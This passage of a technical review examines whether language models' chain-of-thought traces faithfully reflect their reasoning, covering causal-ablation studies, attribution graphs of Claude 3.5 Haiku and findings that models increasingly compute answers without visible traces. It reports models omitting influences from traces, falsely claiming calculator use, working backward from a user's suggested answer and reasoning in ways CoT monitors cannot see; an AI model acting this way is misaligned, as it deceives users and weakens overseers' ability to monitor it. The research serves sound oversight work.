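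Napa and colleagues didn't test altered digits, which may be easier to spot. Still, attention could shift even if nothing in the network represents that someone edited the text. For instance, a head that gives weight to matching numbers would give less weight to the second 604 if it no longer matched the first.

### When the model needs the trace

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that a model can't do without a trace. In their main example, Qwen3-8B reads a patient record with 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values, and chooses among ten thyroid diagnoses. They deleted the sentence about one attribute and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis.

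Let p₁₁ be the probability of the correct diagnosis with the attribute and a trace, p₀₁ the probability with a trace but without the attribute, and p₁₀ the probability with the attribute but no trace. The total effect of the attribute is

TE = p₁₁ − p₀₁

They count the trace as necessary for the answer if p₁₀ is below 0.01. In that case the model almost never gives that answer directly, so the trace can't merely justify an answer the model already had.

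Next, they estimate how often a trace ought to mention the attribute. If the attribute raises the rate of correct answers from 40% to 50%, at least 10 of every 50 correct answers must have depended on it. This share is

R = TE / p₁₁

or zero if TE is negative. R is a lower bound. The model might use a laboratory value every time it is present and still reach the same diagnosis half the time from other evidence when it is absent. R would then be 50%, although the value influenced every answer.

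Let π be the share of correct answers whose traces use the attribute as a reason. The monitorability score is

M₀ = the smaller of 1 and π / R

A score below 1 means the traces name the attribute less often than it must have influenced the answer. If R is 20% and π is 2%, M₀ is 0.1. Bürger and colleagues calculate M₀ only where the total effect exceeds 0.08, partly because they wouldn't expect a trace to mention every tiny influence. M₁ is the same score restricted to cases where the trace is necessary for the answer.

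They place these scores in a scheme of necessity levels, each stricter than the one before:

- At level 0, the model may be able to answer without the trace.
- At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the answer, but it may take account of the attribute separately.
- At level 2, it can't take account of the attribute separately from the trace.
- At level 3.m, it must devote at least m consecutive forward passes mainly to the attribute.

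A model could therefore need its trace even if the trace omits an important influence on the answer. For example, the model might need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then account for the patient's age in a single forward pass at the end.

### Influences that the traces left out

On thyroid diagnosis, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and the attribute "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, so M₀ and M₁ were close to zero. A language model labelled the traces, counting an attribute only if the reasoning used it, because many traces begin by restating the whole record. Its labels agreed with human ones in 93–95% of cases.

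Bürger and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 traces per condition, using one half to select cases and the other to calculate the scores. If they had used the same traces for both, they would have tended to select cases where chance had exaggerated the total effect, which would have made the scores too low.

The thyroxine result may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from medical reasoning. In the example records, the sentence reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use", which carries little information. The requirement that each attribute have an effect in more than five patients guards against chance effects in a single prompt, but not against a sentence like this having a consistent effect across prompts.

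The selection rule also guarantees an interaction in percentage points. Writing p₀₀ for the probability with neither the attribute nor a trace, the interaction between the two is

I = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀)

The first bracket is above 0.08 and the second is below 0.01, which puts I above 0.07. This is a floor effect, and the result may differ on other scales. For example, if the attribute raises the probability from 40% to 50% with a trace and from 0.1% to 0.9% without one, I is +9.2 percentage points but −1.8 in log-odds. We also can't tell how the attribute reaches the answer just from knowing that it matters only with a trace.

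### Holding the words fixed or the internal state as well

To find the route, Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect of each attribute. They took traces that the model had written without the attribute and cut each one off where the model had just settled on an answer. They found this point by making the model answer immediately at 20 places along the trace and choosing the earliest place after which its preferred answer stayed the same. A test at the end of the trace would be uninformative because the answer usually appears in the trace by then, and the model can copy it.

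They then inserted the attribute into the prompt, left the trace unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They did this in two ways.

When only the words were fixed, the network processed the old trace again with the new prompt. Attention heads at each position in the trace could read the attribute, so its influence could build up in the internal state there even though the words stayed the same.

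In the condition that fixed both the words and the internal state, the stored vectors for the trace came from the run without the attribute. The network recomputed only the last token before the answer, so the attribute could affect the answer only through that single forward pass.

The table gives the average effects as shares of the total effect, based on 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine attribute.

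| What could change after they added the attribute | Sex | Query on thyroxine |
|---|---|---|
| The final pass only | about 7% | about 14% |
| The final pass and the internal state of the trace | about 8% | about 22% |
| Everything, including the words (total effect) | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the first two rows is the additional influence that passes through the internal state at the trace's positions when the text is unchanged. It is about eight points for the thyroxine attribute and about one point for sex, which is too small to interpret with 13 patients. An experimenter who fixed only the words and called the result a direct effect would wrongly count this influence as bypassing the trace.

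The last row adds the effect of letting the model write a different trace. About 92% of the influence of sex and 78% of that of the thyroxine attribute appeared only then. Bürger and colleagues conclude that both attributes reach at least level 2, because the model mostly could not apply their influence separately at the end.

However, probabilities may understate the direct effect. In most individual traces, the probability of the correct answer jumped at some point instead of rising gradually. Just after the model settles on an answer, that probability may be close to 0 or 1. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 60%, but from 2% to only 3%. A moderate influence on the model's preferences could therefore show up as a small direct effect at that point.

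Combining a prompt with the attribute and a trace state without it also produces a network state that never occurs in normal use, and it is hard to do correctly. Adding a sentence moves every later token, so Bürger and colleagues had to shift the position numbers of the new prompt to make the two parts fit. Differences in numerical rounding between short and long runs also changed some probabilities by up to about 0.1, more than their threshold for a total effect, until they used runs of equal length.

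### Why most of the influence needed a different trace

A small influence on many words can add up to a large influence on the answer. Suppose the correct diagnosis requires five judgements, such as whether a laboratory value counts as raised, and an attribute increases the chance of each favourable judgement from 80% to 84%. The chance that all five are favourable rises from 33% to 42%, and none of the judgements has to mention the attribute. If an experimenter fixes the words of a trace written without the attribute, all five judgements are already made, so most of the influence disappears.

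*Thought Branches* (2025) reports this kind of gradual influence from hints in the prompt that suggest a particular answer. Hints that changed the answer without appearing in the trace subtly and cumulatively affected the reasoning. The effect persisted after the experimenters removed the hint, as we would expect if the words already written were sustaining it.

Bürger and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may use an attribute implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges for men and women without saying so. Or it may reason about the attribute internally at some length and leave this out of the text. Either would also change the words the model writes, so the experiment can't distinguish them from a small bias at many steps.

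The share of an influence that goes through the trace depends on the kind of influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran a similar analysis of hints in easier multiple-choice questions, holding only the words of the trace fixed. The direct effect was generally larger when information attached to the prompt stated the suggested answer outright. The effect through the trace was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested answer in the question and the correct options in the solved examples. When the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the result varied by model and task. The direct effect was larger on two of three question sets for Gemma 3 4B, while the effect through the trace was larger on two for Llama 3 8B.

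This makes sense if a suggestion that needs no working out can affect the final pass directly, while a subtler one mostly affects the answer by changing the reasoning. But Zaman and Srivastava fix only the words of the trace, so the direct effects they report can include influence through its internal state, as in the second row of the table above.

### What the experiments imply about additivity

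Kang and colleagues give evidence against additivity at one step of an easy task. The effect of the altered number depends strongly on the attention pattern, and the effect of changing one copy of the number depends on the other copy. Bürger and colleagues show that most of an attribute's influence passes through the text. This is evidence of computation in series, but it doesn't settle whether the attribute's direct effect and its effect through the text are additive.

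To test that, they would also need to place a trace written with the attribute after a prompt without it. Take an invented case in which the model gives the correct diagnosis 30% of the time without the attribute and 50% with it. Inserting the attribute while keeping the old trace raises the rate from 30% to 32%, a direct effect of 2 points. The other 18 points need a new trace, but they could arise in different ways:

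| New trace after the old prompt | Effect of the trace alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 48% correct | 18 points | 0 |
| 35% correct | 5 points | +13 points |

If the rate is 48%, the new trace has its full effect even without the attribute in the prompt, so the effects are additive. If it is 35%, the new trace has most of its effect only when the prompt also contains the attribute. This could happen if, for example, the model relies less on a trace that doesn't fit the patient's record. Kang and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, though a trace the model wrote for a nearly identical prompt should cause much less conflict than a false number.

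Zaman and Srivastava did run this reverse condition. They measured the effect of adding the hint while keeping the original trace, and the effect of using the trace written with the hint after removing the hint from the prompt. They call the second effect a natural indirect effect, but it matches the pure indirect effect (PIE) defined earlier for single components. Subtracting both from the total effect would give the interaction, but they compare only the sizes of the two effects.

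The reverse condition would also be difficult to run on patient records, because many traces restate the record at the start. A trace written with the patient's sex in the prompt could bring it back after the experimenter had removed it. Zaman and Srivastava tried to avoid this problem by using only traces that didn't mention the hint, but their automated judge found only 31% of the traces that did mention it according to human labels.

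## Whether a trace that affects the answer also describes how it was reached

Bürger and colleagues found that most of the influence of a patient's sex reached the diagnosis through the trace, although the traces almost never gave it as a reason. A trace can therefore affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. Researchers have used the word "faithful" for at least three different properties:

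- The trace affects the answer, so changing the text would change the answer.
- The trace names the factors that mattered, such as a patient's sex or a user's hint.
- The trace matches the internal computation, so each step it reports is a step the network carried out.

Any one of them can hold without the other two. Suppose a user asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and mentions liking the number 29. Both 23 and 29 are correct, and the remark makes the model more likely to choose 29. The table gives three traces the model might write.

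| Trace | What happens in the network | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| "I looked in a table of primes and found 29." | There is no table. The model copies 29 from the trace, and would answer 23 if the trace contained 23. | It affects the answer |
| "I checked every number from 20 to 30 and found 23 and 29. You like 29, so I chose that." | The network never checked the other numbers. It would answer 29 whatever the trace contained. | It names the factor that mattered |
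| "29 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime." | The network makes these checks in this order, but would answer 29 whatever the trace contained. | It matches the computation |

Cutting, rewording or corrupting a trace tests only whether it affects the answer. An experimenter has to change factors in the prompt to find out whether the trace mentions the ones that influenced the answer. Testing whether the trace matches what the network computed requires an independent account of that computation.

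Whether a trace matches the computation also depends on the size of the steps being compared. When a model writes "604 + 40 = 644", later passes may well retrieve the 644, as Kudo and colleagues found for similar problems. At that level, the trace is accurate. But heuristic neurons may compute the sum inside the pass that produces 644, and the trace doesn't describe them.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

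Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happened inside Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute uses 30 million features, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9", instead of neurons.

For a given prompt, the researchers ran the substitute model with attention weights copied from the original model and added correction terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They removed minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to output. Because the graph describes the substitute, not the original model, they tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original and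 checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

They applied this to three written calculations. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows it computing the square root of 64, which is the calculation in the trace.

In another, Claude had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of calculation, so Lindsey and colleagues think the model guessed. They add that the graph could have missed something. For example, the model might favour digits that put the answer close to 1 or −1, where the cosine of a random angle most often falls.

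The last problem was to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The trace presents this number as a step towards 4, but according to the graph, the network started from 4 and divided it by 5 to get 0.8.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's output away from 0.8, as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the trace consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Claude always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

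Checking the arithmetic might not have exposed the backward step, because the true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. A step can be true and lead to the stated answer even if the model didn't use it to reach that answer.

The graph shows how Claude produced the 0.8 but not how it produced the final 4. Claude may have multiplied 0.8 by 5, in which case the trace affected the answer, or it may have copied the 4 from the user's message. Changing 0.8 to 0.6 in the text and checking whether the answer became 3 would help distinguish these possibilities. Even a single short trace can need both circuit tracing, to show how a step was produced, and text edits, to test whether that step affected the answer.

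### Explanations that come after the answer

An explanation that the model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer, but it can still be accurate. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered "visual disturbances" and then explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

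The graph supports this explanation, which named a factor that affected the answer. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the answer, although the word was not in the prompt. When the experimenters suppressed them, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

Addition gave the opposite result. For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate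 process that gave it no access to its own method.

A trace may describe only part of the computation. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude's features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the output to "Sacramento", so the model does use this two-step path. But the attribution graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin. A trace that went from Dallas to Texas to Austin would describe one path correctly and omit the other. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths like these for almost every prompt they studied, so short traces probably rarely describe the whole computation.

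### How far to trust an attribution graph

The three calculations show that each kind of trace can occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find when they wrote the hint prompt, which made it easier to analyze than an unfamiliar trace.

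Suppressing features provides good evidence when the model's output changes as predicted. Changes in other features can be weaker evidence because the method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects below that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the output.

The graphs' largest gap is that they don't show why the model attended to the user's 4. They take the attention weights as given and show only what the model did with the 4. The researchers conjecture that features related to flattery or to using hints may be involved.

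Another of their experiments shows that freezing the attention weights can change the result. They used a word puzzle to trick Claude into starting to give bomb-making instructions, and it began to refuse only in its second sentence. When they suppressed the features that mark a new sentence and froze the attention weights, Claude refused directly, but when they let the weights respond, the same suppression made it continue with the instructions. A graph with fixed attention would miss this effect of the changing weights. It would also miss the kind of shift that Kang and colleagues found when they altered a number in an addition trace.

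Finding no hidden computation is weak evidence that there is none. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problems should make us only slightly more confident that a model is safe, because their method would quite likely miss the relevant step.

### Changing the text or changing the weights

Circuit tracing takes too much manual work to score thousands of traces, so researchers use measures that take less work. Contextual measures edit the prompt or the trace and check whether the answer changes. The four edits by Lanham and colleagues (early answering, adding a mistake, paraphrasing and filler) are contextual measures.

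Parametric measures change the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues introduced the main one in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They take one step of a trace, such as a statement that rest is good for health, and train the model to give its informative words lower probability. If the model's answer then changes, they count the step as faithful.

Unlearning the knowledge behind a reasoning step comes closer to testing whether the trace matches how the model reached its answer than whether the trace affected that answer. If the answer changes after unlearning, the model needed that knowledge, but it may have used it directly and ignored the written step. Unlearning also covers only what the trace contains, so it can't reveal a hint that the model used but didn't mention.

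Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested whether training a model to score better on one kind of measure also improves its scores on the other. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic). For each question, a model wrote several traces, and the researchers scored them on one measure. They then trained the model on the best trace, or on the contrast between the best and the worst, and scored its new traces on the other measures.

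The contextual scores here measure changes in the probability of the original answer rather than counting changed answers. A trace counts as more faithful if cutting it, adding a mistake or substituting filler lowers that probability more. For paraphrasing, a smaller change counts as more faithful, since a harmless rewording should not affect the answer. Sun and colleagues added a fifth contextual measure, which compares how much each word of the question contributes to the trace and to the answer. They used it only for evaluation because it takes so much computation.

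| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual measure | Parametric measure | 40 of 48 |
| Parametric measure | Contextual measures | 47 of 55 |
| One of the four edits | Another of the four edits | 96 of 144 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of measure are positively linked but asymmetric, with parametric training giving more consistent gains. The size of the gains is better evidence of this asymmetry than the counts, which are nearly equal at 83% in one direction and 85% in the other. Parametric training achieved more than 80% of the gain from direct training on both early answering and filler. In the other direction, training on filler achieved 83% of the direct gain on OpenBookQA, but training on early answering achieved only 23% on LogiQA.

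These gains are small. Training on filler raised the parametric score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, so direct training must have raised it by only about 0.05. A general improvement in the models might also explain part of the agreement, because accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration. But it can't explain all of it, because the scores still tended to rise together on LogiQA, where average accuracy barely changed.

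The four edits agree with one another less than the contextual and parametric measures do. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because three of the edits reward a model for being sensitive to changes in its trace, while paraphrasing rewards it for staying stable. A model could score well on the three just by becoming sensitive to any change in wording.

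The parametric measure also has a narrow range because it relies on unlearning, which works poorly on mathematics and code. Making "40" less likely wouldn't remove the knowledge behind "604 + 40 = 644", and it could damage every other calculation that involves 40. Sun and colleagues therefore tested only questions in ordinary language. They treat all six measures as proxies, since there is no independent record of a model's reasoning to check them against.

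### Removing what both modes share

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for a link between written reasoning and direct answers. They ran each question twice, once alone and once followed by a trace that the model had written. They used only questions that got the same answer both times, so that any gain in accuracy from the trace would not affect the comparison. They then used a single sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the answer position in each run, so a feature had the same meaning in both. That was doubtful in the earlier feature transplants by Chen, Plaat and van Stein.

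They then removed the features that the two runs had in common from the direct run and measured

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability of the answer after removal

A large Δp means the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the trace. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of faithfulness, and a value near zero as a possible sign that the trace justifies an answer the model had already reached.

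Across five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the overlap in features was generally high but hardly predicted Δp. When the overlap was above its median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Two runs can therefore share many features that have little effect on the answer.

The controls are good. Removing an equal number of features that were active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the experimenters matched the size of the change. Removing the direct run's most strongly active features did only slightly more damage than removing the shared ones. The effect of removing shared features was generally largest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was concentrated in a few of them.

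However, the choice of position and questions limits what Δp can show about a trace. At the answer position, both runs are about to produce the same answer, so some of the shared features may only raise the score of, say, option B. A model that made up its reasoning and then copied B from the end of it would have those features too. Δp would be high whether the relevant concepts from the trace had gathered at the answer position, as Wang and colleagues argue, or only the conclusion had gathered there.

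They also removed the shared features from the run with the trace, and the answer lost a similarly large amount of probability. This amounts to a two-by-two test of features and trace. The similar losses imply an interaction near zero on the probability scale, though a floor effect could produce the same result.

Wang and colleagues report that some shared features that had a causal role did not appear in the written reasoning. So even when a trace and a direct answer depend on the same internal concepts, the trace may omit some of them.

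### Hints that the trace does not mention

Many claims that traces are unfaithful come from tests in which the experimenter adds a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model adopts that answer and its trace never mentions the hint, the experimenter counts the trace as unfaithful. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) used this approach, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) applied it to reasoning models.

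Zaman and Srivastava dispute that a trace must be unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. They argue that a hint can influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned there, as some of the hints they tested did. It would be wrong to describe such a trace as merely added to an answer the model had already reached.

This objection is strong against the conclusion that the trace did not affect the answer, since failing to mention the hint does not show whether it did. The objection is weaker against the conclusion that a reader cannot learn from the trace why the model chose its answer, because the omission matters there regardless of how the hint influenced the answer. Suppose that, in Claude's backward calculation, the model did get 4 by multiplying 0.8 by 5. The trace would then have carried the hint's influence to the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava describe, but a reader would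 still mistake a number derived from the user's suggestion for an independent check of it.

No trace can list everything that influenced it. The wording of the question, the order of the options and the examples in the prompt may all have small effects, and we wouldn't call a trace misleading for leaving them out. An omission is more serious when the hint determined the answer and the trace gives other reasons instead. A hint test can show that the hint changed the answer, but showing that the stated reasons didn't affect it requires further evidence, such as an attribution graph or an edit to those reasons.

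The rate of acknowledgement also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. A trace might mention that a professor favours option A only when restating the question. One judge could accept this, while another could require the trace to give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Sun and colleagues left hint tests out of their comparison because the results are sensitive to this choice.

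Even if a trace never mentions a hint, a monitor may detect a weak step when the hint works through the written steps. If the hint acts directly on the final pass instead, the written steps may all be sound, leaving the monitor nothing to detect.

### Solving problems without writing out the steps

Bürger and colleagues point out that the earlier hint tests used questions the model didn't need its trace to answer, so the trace could have been a justification for an answer the model had already computed internally. How often this can happen depends on how much a model can work out without writing, which has grown quickly for the strongest models.

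The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), conclude that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test solved problems that would take the student at most about 6 minutes.

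The minutes estimate how difficult a problem is for a person and don't measure how many steps the network carried out. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to find, even if the calculation is short. Still, the result means we can no longer assume that a model needs its trace for many competition problems, just as we never could for three-digit addition.

AISI's test can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would ignore a trace if it wrote one. The smaller models that Cox and colleagues tested often followed an altered trace on questions they could answer without any trace.

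OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models were better at reasoning without a trace when their base model, the network before any training as an assistant, had a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Since developers train base models to predict text, ordinary progress in that training also tends to improve how well models reason without a trace. OpenAI treats this ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

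*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), gives further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction is the cause.

Some changes to the architecture had a similar effect in OpenAI's study. draganover gives the example of looped transformers, a design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more sequential computation between one written token and the next.

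## How to design a test of the interaction

Arithmetic word problems and heuristic neurons make a good first test of whether a component matters more when a model writes out its reasoning. Suppose a library owns 204 novels and 443 other books, has lent out 158 books, and the model must say how many are left. The direct answer is 489. A reasoning trace would contain 204 + 443 = 647 and then 647 − 158 = 489. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 suits the test because researchers have already mapped its heuristic neurons and it can write the answer in a single forward pass.

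### Choosing the neurons and the questions

The experimenter should find the neurons on one set of questions and test them on another, so that neurons that ranked highly by chance don't inflate the effect. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 problems per operation to find the neurons and another 100 to test them. About 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it, so the experimenter needs the neurons for both addition and subtraction for the library problem.

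Llama 3 8B has about 14,000 neurons in each layer, which makes patching them one at a time slow. Naganna and colleagues made a shortlist with an approximation called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (activation on another problem − activation on this problem) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the outcome changes with the neuron's activation, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. They kept the 2,000 best candidates per layer, actually patched each one, and retained 200. They ranked neurons by average effect plus one standard deviation, to favour large and consistent effects. Subtracting the standard deviation would serve that aim better, because adding it rewards neurons whose effects vary from problem to problem.

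The choice of neurons can also bias the result towards one mode. Neurons that rank highly on direct answers will include any that specialise in direct answers, which lowers the interaction I, while choosing neurons on traces raises it. The experimenter can rank neurons separately just before a direct answer and just before each result in a trace, then test those that rank highly in both. If the sign of I changes when the neurons come from only one of the rankings, it reflects how the neurons were selected more than how the model works.

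Nikankin and Naganna kept only problems that the model had solved. This is sensible for mapping a circuit, but it would distort a test of the interaction. If the main test includes only questions that the intact model answered correctly without a trace, direct accuracy starts at 100% and the ablation can only lower it, while accuracy with a trace doesn't necessarily start at 100%. It's better to use a pilot to choose number sizes and step counts that avoid floor and ceiling effects, and then keep every question.

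The experimenter also needs to choose the scale and the baseline before the main run. For this problem, the baseline for repeated use matters most. To measure it, the experimenter can supply the correct trace up to "647 − 158 =" and check how often the model writes 489 with the neurons intact and with them disabled. If those rates are 98% and 90%, accuracy on a whole trace with two such steps should fall from 96% to 81%, so repeated use alone would explain a loss of about 15 points.

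### Disabling the neurons and a random comparison

Setting a neuron's output to zero removes both its average output and the part that varies with the input, as Park and colleagues explain for attention heads. Replacing the output with its average removes only the part that varies. Park and colleagues used zeros because replacing outputs with the averages they tried showed little difference between groups of heads. They treat the results as evidence about complete removal, not about normal operation.

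For heuristic neurons, replacing each activation with its average is the better main choice. The test concerns what a neuron contributes to this particular sum, and its average may just raise the score of numbers in general. The averages should come from separate questions, half with traces and half without, and both modes should use the same values so that the ablation itself doesn't differ between them. Repeating the test with zeros shows how much the result depends on the replacement value.

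Disabling any few hundred neurons may do some harm, and more harm over a long trace than in a single pass. The random heads in the experiment by Dura and colleagues, for instance, cost 28 points of accuracy with a trace. The comparison therefore needs random neurons, with the same number in each layer and outputs of similar size. Subtracting the interaction for random neurons from the one for the chosen neurons gives

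I_net = [Y(trace, random off) − Y(trace, chosen off)] − [Y(direct, random off) − Y(direct, chosen off)]

The intact model's accuracies cancel out of this formula, but they are still worth reporting because they show whether the random ablation lowered accuracy and whether a floor effect limited the losses.

One random set isn't enough, because some sets will contain an important neuron. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) draws five random sets of heads, excluding the chosen ones. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also averages over five draws, in an experiment that blocks attention to an empty thinking section in the prompt. It picks the heads by how much attention they give to that section, so the choice doesn't depend on the effect of the ablation. It blocks attention only from response positions, which leaves the processing of the prompt intact. The library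 test should likewise disable neurons only from the last token of the prompt onwards, or the model may process the question incorrectly.

### Extra computation as a third factor

A trace adds both content and forward passes, so if disabling the neurons does more harm with a trace, either could be the reason. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can help separate the two because they add passes without adding content about the problem.

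Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler dots. Their 34-million-parameter network had to decide whether a list contained three items that sum to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. It reached 100% accuracy with dots and did much worse without them, even after five times as much training. They propose that each dot can handle one pair of items in parallel, and that later layers then look for a matching third. The network learned this only when its training also included traces with all the pairwise sums written out. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier results did not teach it to use the dots. Commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler.

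More recent models do gain from filler tokens, without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that counting to 300 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internals of two open models while they used filler. The effects range from large gains to total failure.

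| Model and task | Filler | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, systems of equations | dots, counting or letters | 31% | up to 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, four-digit multiplication | counting | 72% | 82% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro, generated arithmetic | counting | 53% | 32% | Greenblatt |
| Qwen3.5-397B, four-digit multiplication | names of animals | 91% | 0% | Baherwani and colleagues |

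The Qwen model failed because the animal names made it write at length instead of giving a short answer. Filler can therefore change more than the amount of computation. Even when filler raises accuracy, extra computation on the problem may not be the reason. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without worked examples in the prompt, counting raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%, so the model could not have been using the filler to work on the problem in that case.

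DeepSeek V3, by contrast, did use the filler dots for the calculation. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values of the equations at the dots, and replacing the internal state there with the state from a matched problem changed 35% of the answers. The values appeared in the same order through the layers as in a direct answer, but were spread over many positions. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to give the model more room for the computation it uses to answer directly, rather than letting it work through the trace silently.

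Filler dots add parallel computation but, unlike written results, don't lengthen the chain of serial steps. Comparing a trace with filler therefore measures the combined effect of the trace's content and the serial computation it makes possible.

With this limit in mind, the experimenter can split the interaction. Let D be the loss of accuracy from disabling the neurons in a given text condition. Then

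I = D(trace) − D(direct) = [D(trace) − D(filler)] + [D(filler) − D(direct)]

If the losses are 30 points with a trace, 22 with filler and 20 with a direct answer, the interaction I is +10 points. Of these, 2 appear with filler alone and the other 8 require the trace. The filler should come after the question and have as many tokens as the trace. On multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points from filler after the question but only 1.6 from filler before it. It is safer to test several kinds of filler than one, and the worked examples should use the same format.

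The analysis should include runs that break the required format. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points from filler on arithmetic, but it wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its responses. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses and scored the rest, which were probably to easier problems. If an ablation makes the model ramble, discarding those runs could create a similar false gain in only one cell of the design.

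### Wang's six arms

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) proposes a design that separates the content of the trace, the internal state and the amount of computation.

| Arm | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Trace | The content of the written steps |
| Trace control | Text of comparable length without that content |
| State | A targeted part of the internal state |
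| State control | A sham change to the internal state |
| Computation | Only the budget, for example by taking a vote over several attempts |

The experimenter decides in advance which pattern of results would support which explanation. The content matters if changing it has an effect that the control text lacks, and the state is judged against its own control in the same way. If the computation arm recovers most of the gains from the other two arms, extra computation explains them. For the library problem, the experimenter would disable the heuristic neurons in the state arm and random neurons in its control.

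The six arms in Wang's design measure the separate effects of changing the trace and changing the state, but they can't measure an interaction because no arm changes both. Crossing the text conditions with the ablations would test both changes together and show whether their effects add.

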